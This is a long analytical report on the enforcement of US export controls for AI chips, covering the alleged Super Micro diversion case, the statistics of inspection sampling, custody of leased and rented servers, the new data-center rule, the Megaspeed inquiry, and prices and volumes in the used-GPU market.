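In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that smugglers staged fake servers for two inspections, one by the manufacturer and one by the Commerce Department. In March 2026, prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, a Super Micro co-founder and board member; Steven Chang, the general manager of the company's Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a broker they describe as a "fixer".

In *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, called Company-1 in the indictment, to order servers containing H100, H200 and B200 chips as if for the company's own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its site in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics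 company then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, a figure the press often misreports as the amount diverted. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, and that the scheme sent "massive quantities" there overall.

Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits as Company-1's orders grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly took steps to get the holds lifted. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it appear Company-1 had enough data-center space for everything it was buying.

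In August 2025 the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, EconoTimes reports. Prosecutors allege that the auditors saw nonworking replicas in a rented warehouse and that the real servers had already gone to China. One auditor was reportedly away staying with a buyer at the time. If every server on the list was a replica and each real one held eight accelerators, the auditors vouched for 16,856 accelerators that were not there.

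The Commerce Department planned its own inspection for December. Sun and another broker allegedly unboxed some of the same dummies, used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the dummies and boxes, and repacked everything in Super Micro's packaging. Surveillance cameras recorded the work, and EconoTimes dates the recording to December 18, the day before the inspection. Sun then allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

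An inspector who compared the stickers with a packing list could have found that they matched perfectly. Prosecutors describe the relabeling as an attempt to pass the inspection, but they do not say in their summary of the charges whether it fooled the officials.

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts: conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). EconoTimes dates the written plea agreement to November 12. The agreement requires him to provide information and testify if prosecutors ask. A judge is due to sentence him in September 2027.

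Sun's plea establishes his own guilt but not what Liaw or Chang knew or ordered. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Liaw denies the charges. He is due in court in 2027. Chang remains at large. Sam Shao, whom prosecutors added as a defendant in December, runs a Chinese electronics company and allegedly helped finance purchases for Megaspeed. *Smuggling of Nvidia Chips by Megaspeed Puts U.S. Export Controls Under New Pressure* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that a co-defendant introduced him at one meeting as Megaspeed's chief financial officer. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed. Super Micro's chief executive, Charles Liang, says the defendants deceived the company.

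### Larger samples or better tests?

Inspectors rarely have time to examine every server in a large data center, so they may check a sample. The chance that a random sample exposes a problem is approximately:

P = 1 − (1 − m × r)ⁿ

Here *m* is the share of servers that are missing, *r* is the chance that the inspector recognizes a missing server when the sample includes one, and *n* is the number of servers checked.

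Suppose 10 percent of the servers are missing and the inspector picks 30 at random from the buyer's list. If the missing servers have left empty spaces in the racks, the inspector will notice any that are in the sample, so *r* is 1. The chance that all 30 are present is 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4 percent, so the inspector has about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one gap.

Now suppose a decoy replaces each missing server and the inspector recognizes one decoy in five. Each pick then has only a 2 percent chance of exposing the fraud, and the chance for the whole sample falls to 45 percent. The table shows how that chance changes with the sample, the test and the share of missing servers.

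| Share missing | Servers checked | Chance of recognizing each one | Chance of finding the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | Certain | 96% |
| 10% | 30 | 1 in 5 | 45% |
| 10% | 60 | 1 in 5 | 70% |
| 10% | 30 | 2 in 5 | 71% |
| 10% | 157 | 1 in 5 | 96% |
| 1% | 30 | Certain | 26% |
| 1% | 30 | 1 in 5 | 6% |

Doubling the sample size and doubling the inspector's chance of recognizing a decoy have almost the same effect in this calculation. In practice, the test of authenticity matters more than the sample size, because the formula assumes that the inspector has an independent one-in-five chance of recognizing each decoy. If the decoys are identical, an inspector who can't tell that the first is fake will probably miss the thirtieth for the same reason.

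Suppose instead that one inspector in five recognizes all of these replicas and the other four recognize none. Checking a sample of 30 servers would then expose the fraud 19 percent of the time, and checking every server in the building would raise that to only 20 percent.

The August 2025 count fits this second calculation better. If the warehouse held only dummies, and the auditors had an independent one-in-five chance of detecting each one they checked, checking ten would have exposed the fraud 89 percent of the time. The auditors recorded 2,107. Perhaps they used a test that dummies would always pass, such as reading labels, or perhaps somebody on the team didn't want to find anything. Counting more servers wouldn't have helped in either case.

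Sample size matters most when only a few servers are missing and nobody has tried to replace them. If 1 percent are missing, an inspector would have to check nearly 300 servers to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. For a buyer with 2,107 servers, 1 percent is 21 servers, or 168 accelerators.

The sample also has to be random. If the buyer chooses which racks the inspector checks, the missing servers may have no chance of being sampled. A decoy could also be a real server with its accelerators removed. Its case and label would be genuine, so the inspector would have to check the modules inside.

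### Making inspections harder to fool

Shorter notice would have made the alleged December relabeling more difficult, since it happened the day before the inspection. It would not have removed the dummies, because they had allegedly been available since August. Surprise therefore works best against buyers who haven't prepared in advance. An unannounced visit risks little where an officer lives nearby, but agents who must fly in may waste the trip if nobody is there to open the building. Host governments are likely to object to unannounced visits by foreign officials. BIS could agree on a date with the government and name the building, or the racks, only on arrival.

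Asking the buyer to switch the machines on is a much better test of authenticity, because a nonworking replica fails it immediately. The test takes almost no effort in a working data center, where the servers are already running. In a warehouse, if each server took half an hour to unpack, connect and start, 30 would take 15 hours. Honest buyers may object that their servers are still in boxes because a building isn't ready, and that unpacking them risks damage. BIS could postpone the test then, but it should set a date for a second visit.

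Inspectors can also check a site's electricity supply, without relying on the machines themselves. At two kilowatts per accelerator, 2,107 eight-GPU servers would need about 34 megawatts. An inspector can ask the utility or the landlord whether the site has that much power, although a buyer may regard its power contract as confidential.

Sellers already have reason to ask about a site's power and bandwidth capacity. Focus Taiwan reports that in the Taiwanese case involving 130 servers, sales staff and technicians had to inspect the site for any order of more than eight servers. Prosecutors allege that the defendants concealed that the supposed site lacked the electricity and bandwidth for all 130. A site visit could easily have missed this if no one measured the power supply.

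A server that starts up may still not be the one that was exported. To identify it, the inspector can read the accelerators' serial numbers and UUIDs electronically, which new stickers would not change, and compare them with the integrator's list. Reading them takes minutes per server, and an operator's management software could collect them from a whole building, which would make sampling unnecessary. Comparing the results from several sites would also reveal a buyer that had shown the same servers twice. The work would fall mainly to the integrator, which would have to give BIS its lists, and to BIS, which would have to store them securely.

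Electronic readings can be faked because the operator controls the software and could program it to return false numbers. Inspectors could connect their own equipment, but a data center has good reason to keep a foreign government's device away from machines that hold customers' data. A stronger method would use a secret key inside the chip. The inspector would send a random number, the chip would sign it with the key, and the designer would confirm the signature. A replica could not do this, though a dishonest operator might relay the request to the real chip in another country. To prevent this, the inspector would need to unplug the server's outside connections first, which an operator with paying tenants would resist. The idea behind the Chip Security Act is to confirm a chip's location remotely.

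BIS could cover more sites by using outside auditors. If a visit cost $20,000, that would be roughly 0.1 percent of the value of the Dublin company's 64 servers, which are worth about $18 million at $281,000 each, but 7 percent for a buyer with a single used server. The auditor's independence is a bigger problem than the price. A buyer that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one, and a seller's auditors may be reluctant to lose a large customer. BIS could assign auditors at random from an approved list and pay them from a common fee. The auditors would still need the buyer's permission to enter, so the right to inspect would have to be in the sales contract, which does not bind the next owner.

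Video calls are the cheapest option. An inspector in Washington could ask an employee to walk to a randomly chosen rack, read a serial number and switch a server off and on, within an hour. But the employee could be in a different building from the listed one, and AI can now generate convincing footage. BIS can use calls to help decide which sites to visit, but it should not count a call that finds no problems as a completed verification.

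Continuous camera recording makes it harder to deceive inspectors with a staged tour, because the cameras also capture the preparations, as they allegedly did in the Super Micro case. The equipment and storage are cheap compared with the servers, but operators and their tenants would object to giving a foreign government a permanent view of a private building. An operator could keep the recordings itself and hand over only the days an inspector picked at random, but the inspector would need a way to detect editing.

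## Who has custody of chips that are leased, colocated or rented out?

The company that runs a data center usually has custody of the chips inside it, regardless of who owns or uses them. An inspector who finds every server in its rack knows where the chips are, but not who is using them. Finding that out requires the customer records of the company that rents out the computing, and sometimes those customers' own records. Until November 2026, most operators had little reason under US export law to ask who their tenants really were.

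### Six arrangements

In colocation, a company puts its own servers in somebody else's building and pays for space, power and cooling. The landlord controls the doors, but the customer often has a locked cage and the only passwords to the servers. The landlord can check the entry log to see who visited and the electricity meter to see whether the servers are running. If the customer starts renting its servers to a new tenant over the internet, the landlord would not normally find out.

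In an equipment lease, the lessor buys the servers and hands them to the lessee for a few years. The lessor wants the same machines back, so the lease normally lists their serial numbers. Leases also commonly forbid the lessee to move or sublet the machines without consent, which in effect gives the lessee a private duty to report transfers to the lessor. But a lessor that receives its rent on time has little reason to inspect the machines in person.

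In a sale and leaseback, a company that needs cash sells its servers to a financier and rents them back the same day. The owner changes, but the machines stay in the same racks and do the same work. Like the Dublin company's sale to a bank, this is arguably not a transfer under US export law.

For very large purchases, investors may set up a special-purpose company to own the chips, borrow against them and lease them to an AI or cloud company. This complicates the headquarters test, because a company with five investors and no majority owner may have no obvious ultimate parent. The investors can also sell their shares without any change to the invoices, leases or serial numbers.

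A cloud reseller need not own any chips. It contracts for a block of computing power and sells it in smaller pieces, perhaps to another reseller. The operator and each reseller know their own customers but may not know the buyers further down the chain, so information about use gets lost, much as information about hardware does among distributors.

Hourly rental produces the most detailed record of use, because the operator can't bill customers without knowing when each one started and stopped. One accelerator may serve a dozen customers in a day. But each bill names an account holder, and the operator may know little more about them than an email address and a card number.

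| Arrangement | Owner | Holder | User | Record of a new user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colocation | The building's customer | Landlord and customer | The customer or its tenants | The customer's own files |
| Equipment lease | Lessor | Lessee, or a data center it hires | Lessee or its tenants | Lessor's consent, if the lessee asks for it |
| Sale and leaseback | Financier | The seller, as before | The seller, as before | As for a lease |
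| Special-purpose owner | The special-purpose company | Data-center operator | AI or cloud company, or its tenants | The lease, for a new lessee only |
| Cloud reseller | Operator or its lessor | Operator | The reseller's customers | The reseller's customer file |
| Hourly rental | Operator or its lessor | Operator | Account holders | Billing and access logs |

Companies often combine these arrangements. The Dublin company's servers involve an outside owner, a local operator and a tenant in Seoul, and adding a lender and a reseller would make five companies. Each would have accurate records, but no single one might be able to name the owner, the building and the final user.

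### Why renting was not an export

BIS's older position followed from the definition of an export as a shipment or transmission of an item. A tenant sends data to a server and receives results, but the server doesn't move. BIS treated remotely hosted software similarly. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a company could let foreigners run a program on its American server as long as they couldn't download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

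This position was easy to apply, and it had a security argument in its favor, since an operator can cut off a tenant in seconds but nobody can recall a server that is already in Shanghai. The argument against it is that a tenant can download a trained model and keep it after the rental ends, when the tenant may no longer need the chips that trained it.

Chinese companies evidently valued this access. On November 12, 2026, a week before the new rule took effect, the Thai news site RYT9 reported that Chinese AI companies were hurrying to rent NVIDIA computing power abroad in case Washington restricted it.

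### Section 744.24

The new control, section 744.24 of the EAR, requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips when the party doing so knows that the chips will go into a data center that supplies significant computing power to companies with a parent in China, elsewhere in Country Group D:5, or in Macau. It does not redefine renting as an export. The requirement applies whether the data center supplies the computing power directly or indirectly, such as through a reseller. BIS reviews applications case by case.

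"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. NVIDIA advertises 1,979 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers for the standard server version of its H100, but that figure counts the benefit of skipping zeros, which TPP excludes. Halving it to 989.5 and multiplying by 16 gives a TPP of 15,832. This is consistent with the January policy of the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), which names the H200, a chip with the same peak speed, as an example of a chip below 21,000 TPP. The 758th H100 therefore crosses the threshold, which takes 95 servers of eight chips each. With the newer B200, at a TPP of about 36,000, it takes 42 such servers.

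The threshold applies to the computing that these customers receive, so a data center with 10,000 H100s could still rent 700 of them to a Chinese company. It is not entirely clear from the published summaries whether the computing supplied to several customers is added together. The word "aggregate" suggests that it is, but Wiley describes supply to "an entity". Morrison Foerster specifically suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and the method of adding up.

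TPP also measures speed rather than the amount of work done. If the limit is read literally, renting 758 H100s to a Chinese company for one hour would exceed it, but renting 700 for a year would not, even though the year-long rental would provide about 8,000 times as much computing.

BIS counts linked data centers together. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance work and copy data as a unified whole. Suppose the Dublin company's 64 servers contain 512 H100s, and a Shanghai company's subsidiary replaces the tenant in Seoul. Those chips total about 8.1 million TPP, which is under the 12 million limit. But the total would pass the limit if the Malaysian operator linked the site to another building where Chinese-owned customers already use 246 H100s, and the Dublin company might not know that building exists.

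The control also covers changes of use after the original export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) puts the duty to get a license on "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer". A change of end use within a country already counts as an in-country transfer, so BIS could apply the control to a new tenant without defining a new kind of event. It has not made clear whether the owner, the operator or a reseller should apply for the license when each knows only some of the facts. The operator is usually in the best position to apply.

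Commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show users of online shops and social networks, are exempt because BIS considers them less dangerous than systems that could support military or intelligence work. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) adds that the exemption comes with reporting and due-diligence conditions. An operator will find it hard to verify a claim that chips are being used for a recommender system, because the same accelerators can switch from ranking videos to training a language model within a day, and a bill for computing time would look the same for both.

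Data centers that already supplied this much computing before the rule came out have 90 days to obtain a license, or "face future export restrictions". Counting from November 19, the deadline is February 17, 2027. The 90 days include the time BIS takes to decide. Applicants also have to tell BIS about their Chinese customers, while lawyers and the agency disagree about whether some earlier deployments were legal. Some operators may prefer to drop those customers rather than apply.

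### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out computing power for training AI models. *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it was one of NVIDIA's biggest customers. US officials have been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed helped Chinese customers obtain restricted chips. The company denies wrongdoing.

That suspicion could cover several kinds of conduct. Megaspeed might have rented out servers in Malaysia to Chinese companies, which US rules generally allowed at the time. It might have bought servers for a Chinese company that was their real end user, which would have required a license even if the servers never left Malaysia. Or it might have sent servers to China. Only a shipment to China would leave servers missing from the racks, so investigators would need contracts, payment records and customer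 files to tell an ordinary rental from a disguised purchase.

In a joint statement with the Commerce Department on November 17, 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) said that Commerce had opened its investigation after noticing suspicious activity. According to the statement, Commerce asked NVIDIA in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June NVIDIA put the company on its "no sell" list. That month BIS agents and Singaporean officials carried out an on-site end-use check and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The two departments did not say how many servers the agents saw or what they concluded.

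Much of the rest comes from unnamed officials quoted by The New York Times. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) identifies which claims are allegations. In August 2025, NVIDIA's general counsel allegedly emailed BIS officials about the case and said Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler had approved the contact. The officials declined a meeting, and Kessler told them within hours to handle the case "strictly by the book". Later that year, Commerce allegedly paused its work at the Justice Department's request.

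The Justice Department's reported request would be enough to explain the pause, because agencies often stand aside when prosecutors take over. The headline of Stanciuc (2026), *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*, could suggest that the email caused the pause, but the order of events does not establish that.

Congress is now asking about the same events. EconoTimes' *House Democrats Seek Nvidia Records in Megaspeed Export Probe* (2026) reports that House Democrats Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks gave Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick until December 1 to hand over documents on NVIDIA's contacts with the investigators. The two Democrats want to know whether NVIDIA influenced the investigation. Earlier in November, the Republican chairs of three House committees had invited NVIDIA's chief executive to a closed briefing. The joint statement alleged no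 wrongdoing by NVIDIA or Commerce officials.

Singapore's government asked the United States for help in September 2025 and says it received "limited information or assistance", according to Public Trust Tracker. The company's records and bank accounts may be in Singapore, its servers in Malaysia and its suppliers' files in California, so neither government can easily reconstruct the chain of custody alone.

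On November 23, BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand on the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the rule as citing a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting advanced chips. BIS made no finding that diversion had occurred. No charges against Megaspeed were public as of December 1, although prosecutors in the Super Micro case have since accused a defendant of hiding orders for Megaspeed.

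EconoTimes' *Chinese Filings Link Nvidia Partner's Dell Servers to Shanghai AI Firm* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Aperia Cloud Services, another NVIDIA partner in Singapore, bought Dell servers with H800 chips, and that Chinese government filings later linked the servers to an AI company in Shanghai. Bloomberg did not say how the Shanghai company acquired them. The date matters because NVIDIA designed the H800 for China and could lawfully sell it there until the United States tightened its rules in October 2023.

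### Chinese-owned companies in California

CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (November 25, 2026) traces two NVIDIA customers in California to Chinese owners. Faisal (2026) describes the findings in *CBS Investigation*. RiCloud AI, in San Jose, belongs to Yuxing InfoTech, which is based in Shenzhen and listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. NVIDIA made RiCloud a partner about ten weeks after RiCloud was incorporated, and records sales to it as domestic. The other company, Aivres, used to be called Inspur, like its Chinese parent. The United States blacklisted the parent in March 2023, but Aivres is not on the blacklist.

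Selling chips to either company inside the United States normally needs no license, because the headquarters rule applies only abroad. Section 744.24 apparently has the same limit. It covers only exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, so it would not apply if RiCloud rented servers in San Jose to a company in Shanghai. EconoTimes reports that on November 12 a group of senators urged the Commerce Department to deal with American subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

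CBS also found that RiCloud had agreed to lease 300 servers with B300 chips to Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese company previously known for importing whisky, for $120 million. That is $400,000 a server, around the top of the price range for buying an eight-GPU machine. At eight chips per server, the deal covers 2,400 chips. Even if each were only as fast as the older H100, together they would supply 38 million TPP, more than three times the new threshold. The company may intend to move into renting out computing. If so, the lease would name only the company, and anyone who wanted to identify the users would have to ask for its customer list.

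Aivres shipped much more, exporting at least $5.6 billion worth of technology to Southeast Asia from April 2024 to February 2026, according to a New York Times analysis of trade records that CBS cited. About $3 billion of that was computers with NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, or roughly 60,000 accelerators at $50,000 each. Kommersant's *CBS* (2026) reports that the computers went to Megaspeed and to another company, Aolani, in Malaysia, which provide cloud services to Chinese customers including Alibaba. Journalists could identify the exporter, the destination and an approximate value from the trade records, but not who used the machines after installation.

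None of this proves a violation. Kommersant notes that US authorities have not accused RiCloud or Yuxing of one. CBS did not accuse NVIDIA either. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports more generally that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold chips onward to Southeast Asia. Whether each deal was lawful depends on its date, the real end user and what the exporter knew.

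### What lenders know

A lender that accepts GPUs as collateral needs to know what it could seize, so before lending it typically asks for a list of the machines with their serial numbers and addresses. It may also require quarterly updates, reserve a right to inspect, and forbid the borrower to sell or move anything without consent. Because income from renting out the computing power repays the loan, the lender may read the contracts with the largest customers too. Lenders can therefore know who owns the chips, where they are and who the main users are, and it is rare in this trade for one party to know all three.

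Some information about who has a claim on chips is public. In the United States, a lender protects its claim by filing a short notice, called a UCC-1 financing statement, normally in the state where the borrower is registered. The notice names the borrower and lender and describes the collateral, so a buyer of used servers can check whether someone else has a claim on them.

These notices make a poor custody record. They need not include serial numbers, and many cover "all assets". A Delaware company with servers in Johor would appear in Delaware's files, with nothing to show that the servers are in Johor. A notice usually lapses after five years unless the lender renews it, but it can stay on file after the borrower has repaid the loan. Airlines' creditors have a better system, an international registry that records claims against airframes and engines by the manufacturer's serial number.

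If the borrower defaults, the lender can repossess the servers. US commercial law also lets it disable them on site and sell them from there. If the servers are in Malaysia, handing them to a new operator would change the end user, which would now require a US license. Trucking them to a warehouse in Singapore would be a reexport. A lender that usually repossesses trucks or printing presses might overlook both rules, and its public notice would still name the old borrower. So the lender may hold the best list of the chips until the default, then make an unreported transfer when it resells them.

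BIS could use loan inventories to check an operator's figures, as it can use sellers' reports to check arrivals. A lender would probably want legal protection first, since reporting a missing server to the government could reduce the value of its loan. Many operators buy their chips without borrowing, so this source would cover only part of the market.

### Objections to tracing customers

Cloud customers expect operators not to look at their work. A drug company, for example, would not want its cloud operator to examine its molecules or a foreign government to receive a list of its projects. For most of section 744.24, the operator needs to know only who the customer is, who owns it and how much computing it rents. The recommender exemption, however, depends on what the customer is doing, so the operator needs to know that too. An operator could accept a signed statement from the customer,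 but the Thai order for 750 servers showed that a signature can be very weak evidence.

The cost of checking customers is a weaker objection. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour per chip, a customer that rents 758 H100s all year pays about $13.3 million. The operator probably already knows a good deal about a customer that large, if only to be sure it will pay. Small customers need less attention unless several of them share an owner.

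Ownership can be hard to establish. CBS could identify RiCloud's parent from corporate filings because the parent is a listed company. A private firm with nominee shareholders could leave far fewer traces, and a small operator in Johor can't force anyone to reveal the real owners. BIS could help by publishing its own findings on ownership, or by defining checks that protect an honest operator whose customer lied. Clear limits on those checks would also address part of the industry's complaint about complexity. In comments on the AI Diffusion Rule, SIA (2025), the American chip industry's trade association, called the rule "poorly calibrated" and objected that the government had not formally consulted the industry. Those comments were about a different and much broader system, so they are not evidence that checking large tenants is unworkable.

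Operators may also argue that tracing will drive customers to competitors that ask fewer questions. A Chinese company could rent 7,000 H100s by taking 700 at each of ten unlinked data centers, keeping every site below the threshold. Training one large model across them would be difficult without fast connections, and those connections might make the sites count as "linked". Serving a finished model to users is much easier to divide, because each site can run its own copy. Even if each of the ten operators checked its customer's ownership carefully, it would see only a tenth of the total.

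## Where do used data-center GPUs go?

Used data-center GPUs go mainly to smaller cloud companies, businesses and research institutions that can't afford the newest chips or don't need them. Dealers handle much of this trade. Resale within the United States normally requires no license or report, so nobody knows how many chips are resold. Buyers in China will pay far more for some of the same chips, which gives some sellers a reason not to ask who the customer is.

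### Sellers, dealers and lots

Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI*, a market guide from the industry firm Luxor, names the largest cloud companies as the main source of used GPUs, since they sell older machines when they install new ones. Companies that close AI projects and some cryptocurrency miners also sell. A failed startup's servers may reach the market through its lender, and public universities in the United States often auction surplus equipment.

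The biggest buyers are "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that specialize in renting out GPUs. Philpot estimates that neoclouds run about a third of AI workloads. Research institutions also buy used GPUs, as do companies in regions where new ones are hard to get. New GPUs may be scarce in a region because NVIDIA serves larger customers first or because the United States refuses to license sales there. A dealer with an order from such a region needs to know which reason applies.

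ITAD firms such as Procurri buy machines from cloud companies, then test and resell them. Resellers such as Alta Technologies deal in servers and individual GPUs, and offer their own warranties. In July 2026 Compute Exchange, an online marketplace, began matching buyers of used H100s and A100s with suppliers it considers qualified, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026). Stoa's *The market behind AI hardware* describes another online marketplace, where buyers request quotes for servers of four or eight GPUs in new, refurbished and used grades.

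Some used GPUs are offered in very large lots. In October 2026, the equipment vendor Core 4 Solutions listed an entire supercomputer, with 300 racks and 9,600 A100s, on eBay for $59.7 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay*.

The A100 dates from 2020 but is still a controlled chip. It performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 4,992, so the eBay machine has about 48 million TPP. That is four times the threshold in the November 2026 control on foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies. An American company could still buy the machine without telling the government, then sell the racks one at a time to other American companies.

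The buyer of a used server typically receives an invoice, a packing list and perhaps a test report. ITAD firms also certify that they have wiped the data, but these certificates usually list the serial numbers of the drives that held it. A complete set of papers may therefore not identify any of the server's accelerators.

### Lawful, gray and illegal sales

On the lawful secondary market, the owner is free to sell the chips and the buyer is free to receive them. On the gray market, genuine products move outside the manufacturer's authorized channels, which may break a contract without breaking any law. Smuggling means moving chips to a place or user without a legally required license.

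The same server can pass through lawful resale, the gray market and smuggling. Suppose a company in Texas buys a server under a contract that forbids resale, and sells it anyway to a company in Ohio. This is a gray-market sale, but the contract doesn't bind the Ohio company, which may lawfully sell the server to a university in Michigan. If the Ohio company instead ships the server to Shenzhen without an export license, that is smuggling.

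*A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* (Amir, 2026) reports that the reseller claimed to have servers ready to ship to Russia. The servers may have reached Malaysia in a lawful sale, although a sale to a company with a Chinese parent has needed a license since 2023. Shipping them on to Russia would also need a US license, which BIS would almost certainly refuse.

People in China often see the trade as an ordinary market. *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (Gamers Nexus, 2025), a hardware reviewer's investigation, reached that conclusion about what Washington calls a black market after interviews with middlemen, users and repair shops there. Several people answered the same question with an idiom that means turning a blind eye. But *倒卖B300* (2026), an investigation by the Chinese business magazine 财经杂志, warns that participants run legal risks in both China and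 the United States.

The magazine followed a broker who flew to Shenzhen in August 2026 to buy B300 servers. He heard that an owner was staying at a hotel and found 40 or 50 people waiting there, all middlemen. Two months later he had not completed a deal. Another broker said owners want middlemen because each one further separates them from the risk. Each additional middleman also makes it harder to trace a server back to its owner.

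The first broker's better idea was to search public customs and tax information for trading companies that had imported technology and suddenly paid large tax bills. Investigators could use the same method.

### Prices and volumes

There is no reliable public record of what used GPUs sell for. Laurent (2026) cautions in *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* that the available figures are mostly asking prices from particular sales channels and do not establish a market-wide discount to new chips.

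A100 prices differ widely between these channels. In early 2026 Philpot found refurbished 40-gigabyte cards at about $7,800 and an 80-gigabyte card at about $18,900. *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs*, published in April 2026 by the reseller Standard Mobile Company, gives a range of $2,800 to $4,500 for used A100s. The eBay supercomputer works out at about $6,200 per A100, including everything else in the racks. Philpot also found a used baseboard with eight A100s on eBay for $14,500, or about $1,800 each, probably cheap because the buyer would need a compatible server. Such a sale also separates the modules from the server whose serial number appears on the earlier paperwork.

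Chinese prices are much higher for the newest chips. According to 财经杂志, a B300 server that costs about $550,000 from the factory sold in Shenzhen for 5.5 to 7 million yuan in April 2026 and more than 17 million yuan, or about $2.5 million, in October. By early December sellers were asking $3 million, according to *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026), and a Shenzhen reseller said B300s were out of stock. Buyers who wanted a machine immediately had to settle for H200s, H100s or even A100s. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reported that prices for five-year-old A100 servers had already tripled by June, to as much as $82,000.

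The table assumes eight accelerators per server. Stoa's prices are undated and illustrative.

| Product | Market and date | Price | Per accelerator | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 40 GB, refurbished | US, early 2026 | $7,800 | $7,800 | Philpot |
| A100 server | China, June 2026 | Up to $82,000 | Up to $10,250 | James |
| H100 server, used | US, early 2026 | $150,000–180,000 | $18,750–22,500 | Philpot |
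| H200 | Stoa, undated | $33,850 | $33,850 | Stoa |
| B200 | Stoa, undated | $43,860 | $43,860 | Stoa |
| B300 server, new | US, early 2026 | About $500,000 | $62,500 | Philpot |
| B300 server | China, December 2026 | $3 million | $375,000 | 方 |

In 2024, by contrast, smuggled chips cost only slightly more than chips sold in the United States, according to reports that Grunewald and Fist collected. The new gap suggests that smuggling has become harder, but demand for AI chips has also grown, and prices alone don't show how much each contributed.

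Used chips have also kept their value better than many people expected outside China. Barkr, a company active in the market, publishes a monthly index of resale prices that compares each GPU model with itself over time, so that a shift in sales toward newer models does not look like a price rise. The index rose from 100 in July 2024 to a high of 118.2 in March 2026. Philpot describes used H100s falling sharply from a peak of $50,000 in mid-2024, but Barkr found that prices barely moved in the second half of that year. Perhaps few buyers paid the peak price. B200s were selling for more in September 2026 than at their launch a year earlier (MPAK, 2026, *Доходность выше, чем у Bitcoin. ИИ-ускорители Nvidia B200 сейчас продаются дороже*).

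Volumes are even less certain than prices. Standard Mobile Company values the GPUs that AI upgrades displaced in 2025 and 2026 at $4.2 billion on the secondary market. That would be between 930,000 and 1.5 million chips if they were all A100s at the company's own prices, or 210,000 if they were all H100s at $20,000. Future volumes could be much larger. Philpot estimates that the largest cloud companies spend more than $300 billion a year on GPUs at an average price of about $35,000, which implies more than 8 million chips a year. Many of these could come up for resale between 2028 and 2030.

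### How long the chips stay useful

The longer a GPU stays useful, the more owners it can have. Companies assume different useful lives in their accounts. In 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some servers from six years to five, while Meta extended its own to five and a half. The investor Michael Burry argues that two to three years is realistic, and that the industry will understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. These figures are weak evidence of how long the hardware lasts, because the choice of depreciation schedule also changes a company's reported profit.

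Retirement dates are better evidence of how long GPUs stay in service. Philpot reports that Microsoft's Azure cloud retired its K80, P100 and P40 GPUs in 2023, seven to nine years after their launch, and its V100s after about seven and a half. NVIDIA released new generations less often in those years, so customers may stop using today's chips sooner. But a chip used for seven years would still outlast the five years for which exporters must normally keep their records.

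Some modules fail much earlier. Meta recorded 148 GPU failures in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, which is about 6 percent a year. Philpot gives 9 percent, which matches Meta's data if one adds the 72 memory failures that Meta counted separately. If every failure led to a replacement, an eight-GPU server would have two to four replacements in five years, and the integrator's parts list would probably be wrong before the first owner sold the machine.

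### Shortage and surplus

In a shortage, owners keep their old chips. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that customers booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September 2026, although before late 2025 most observers had expected H100 and H200 rents to fall considerably as newer chips arrived. On September 7, 2026, an H100 rented for $3.28 an hour, up 22 percent in a month, according to 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026). An owner who rented one out 70 percent of the time at that rate would earn about $20,000 a year before costs, roughly what a used H100 sells for as part of a server. Few owners would sell at that price unless they needed cash.

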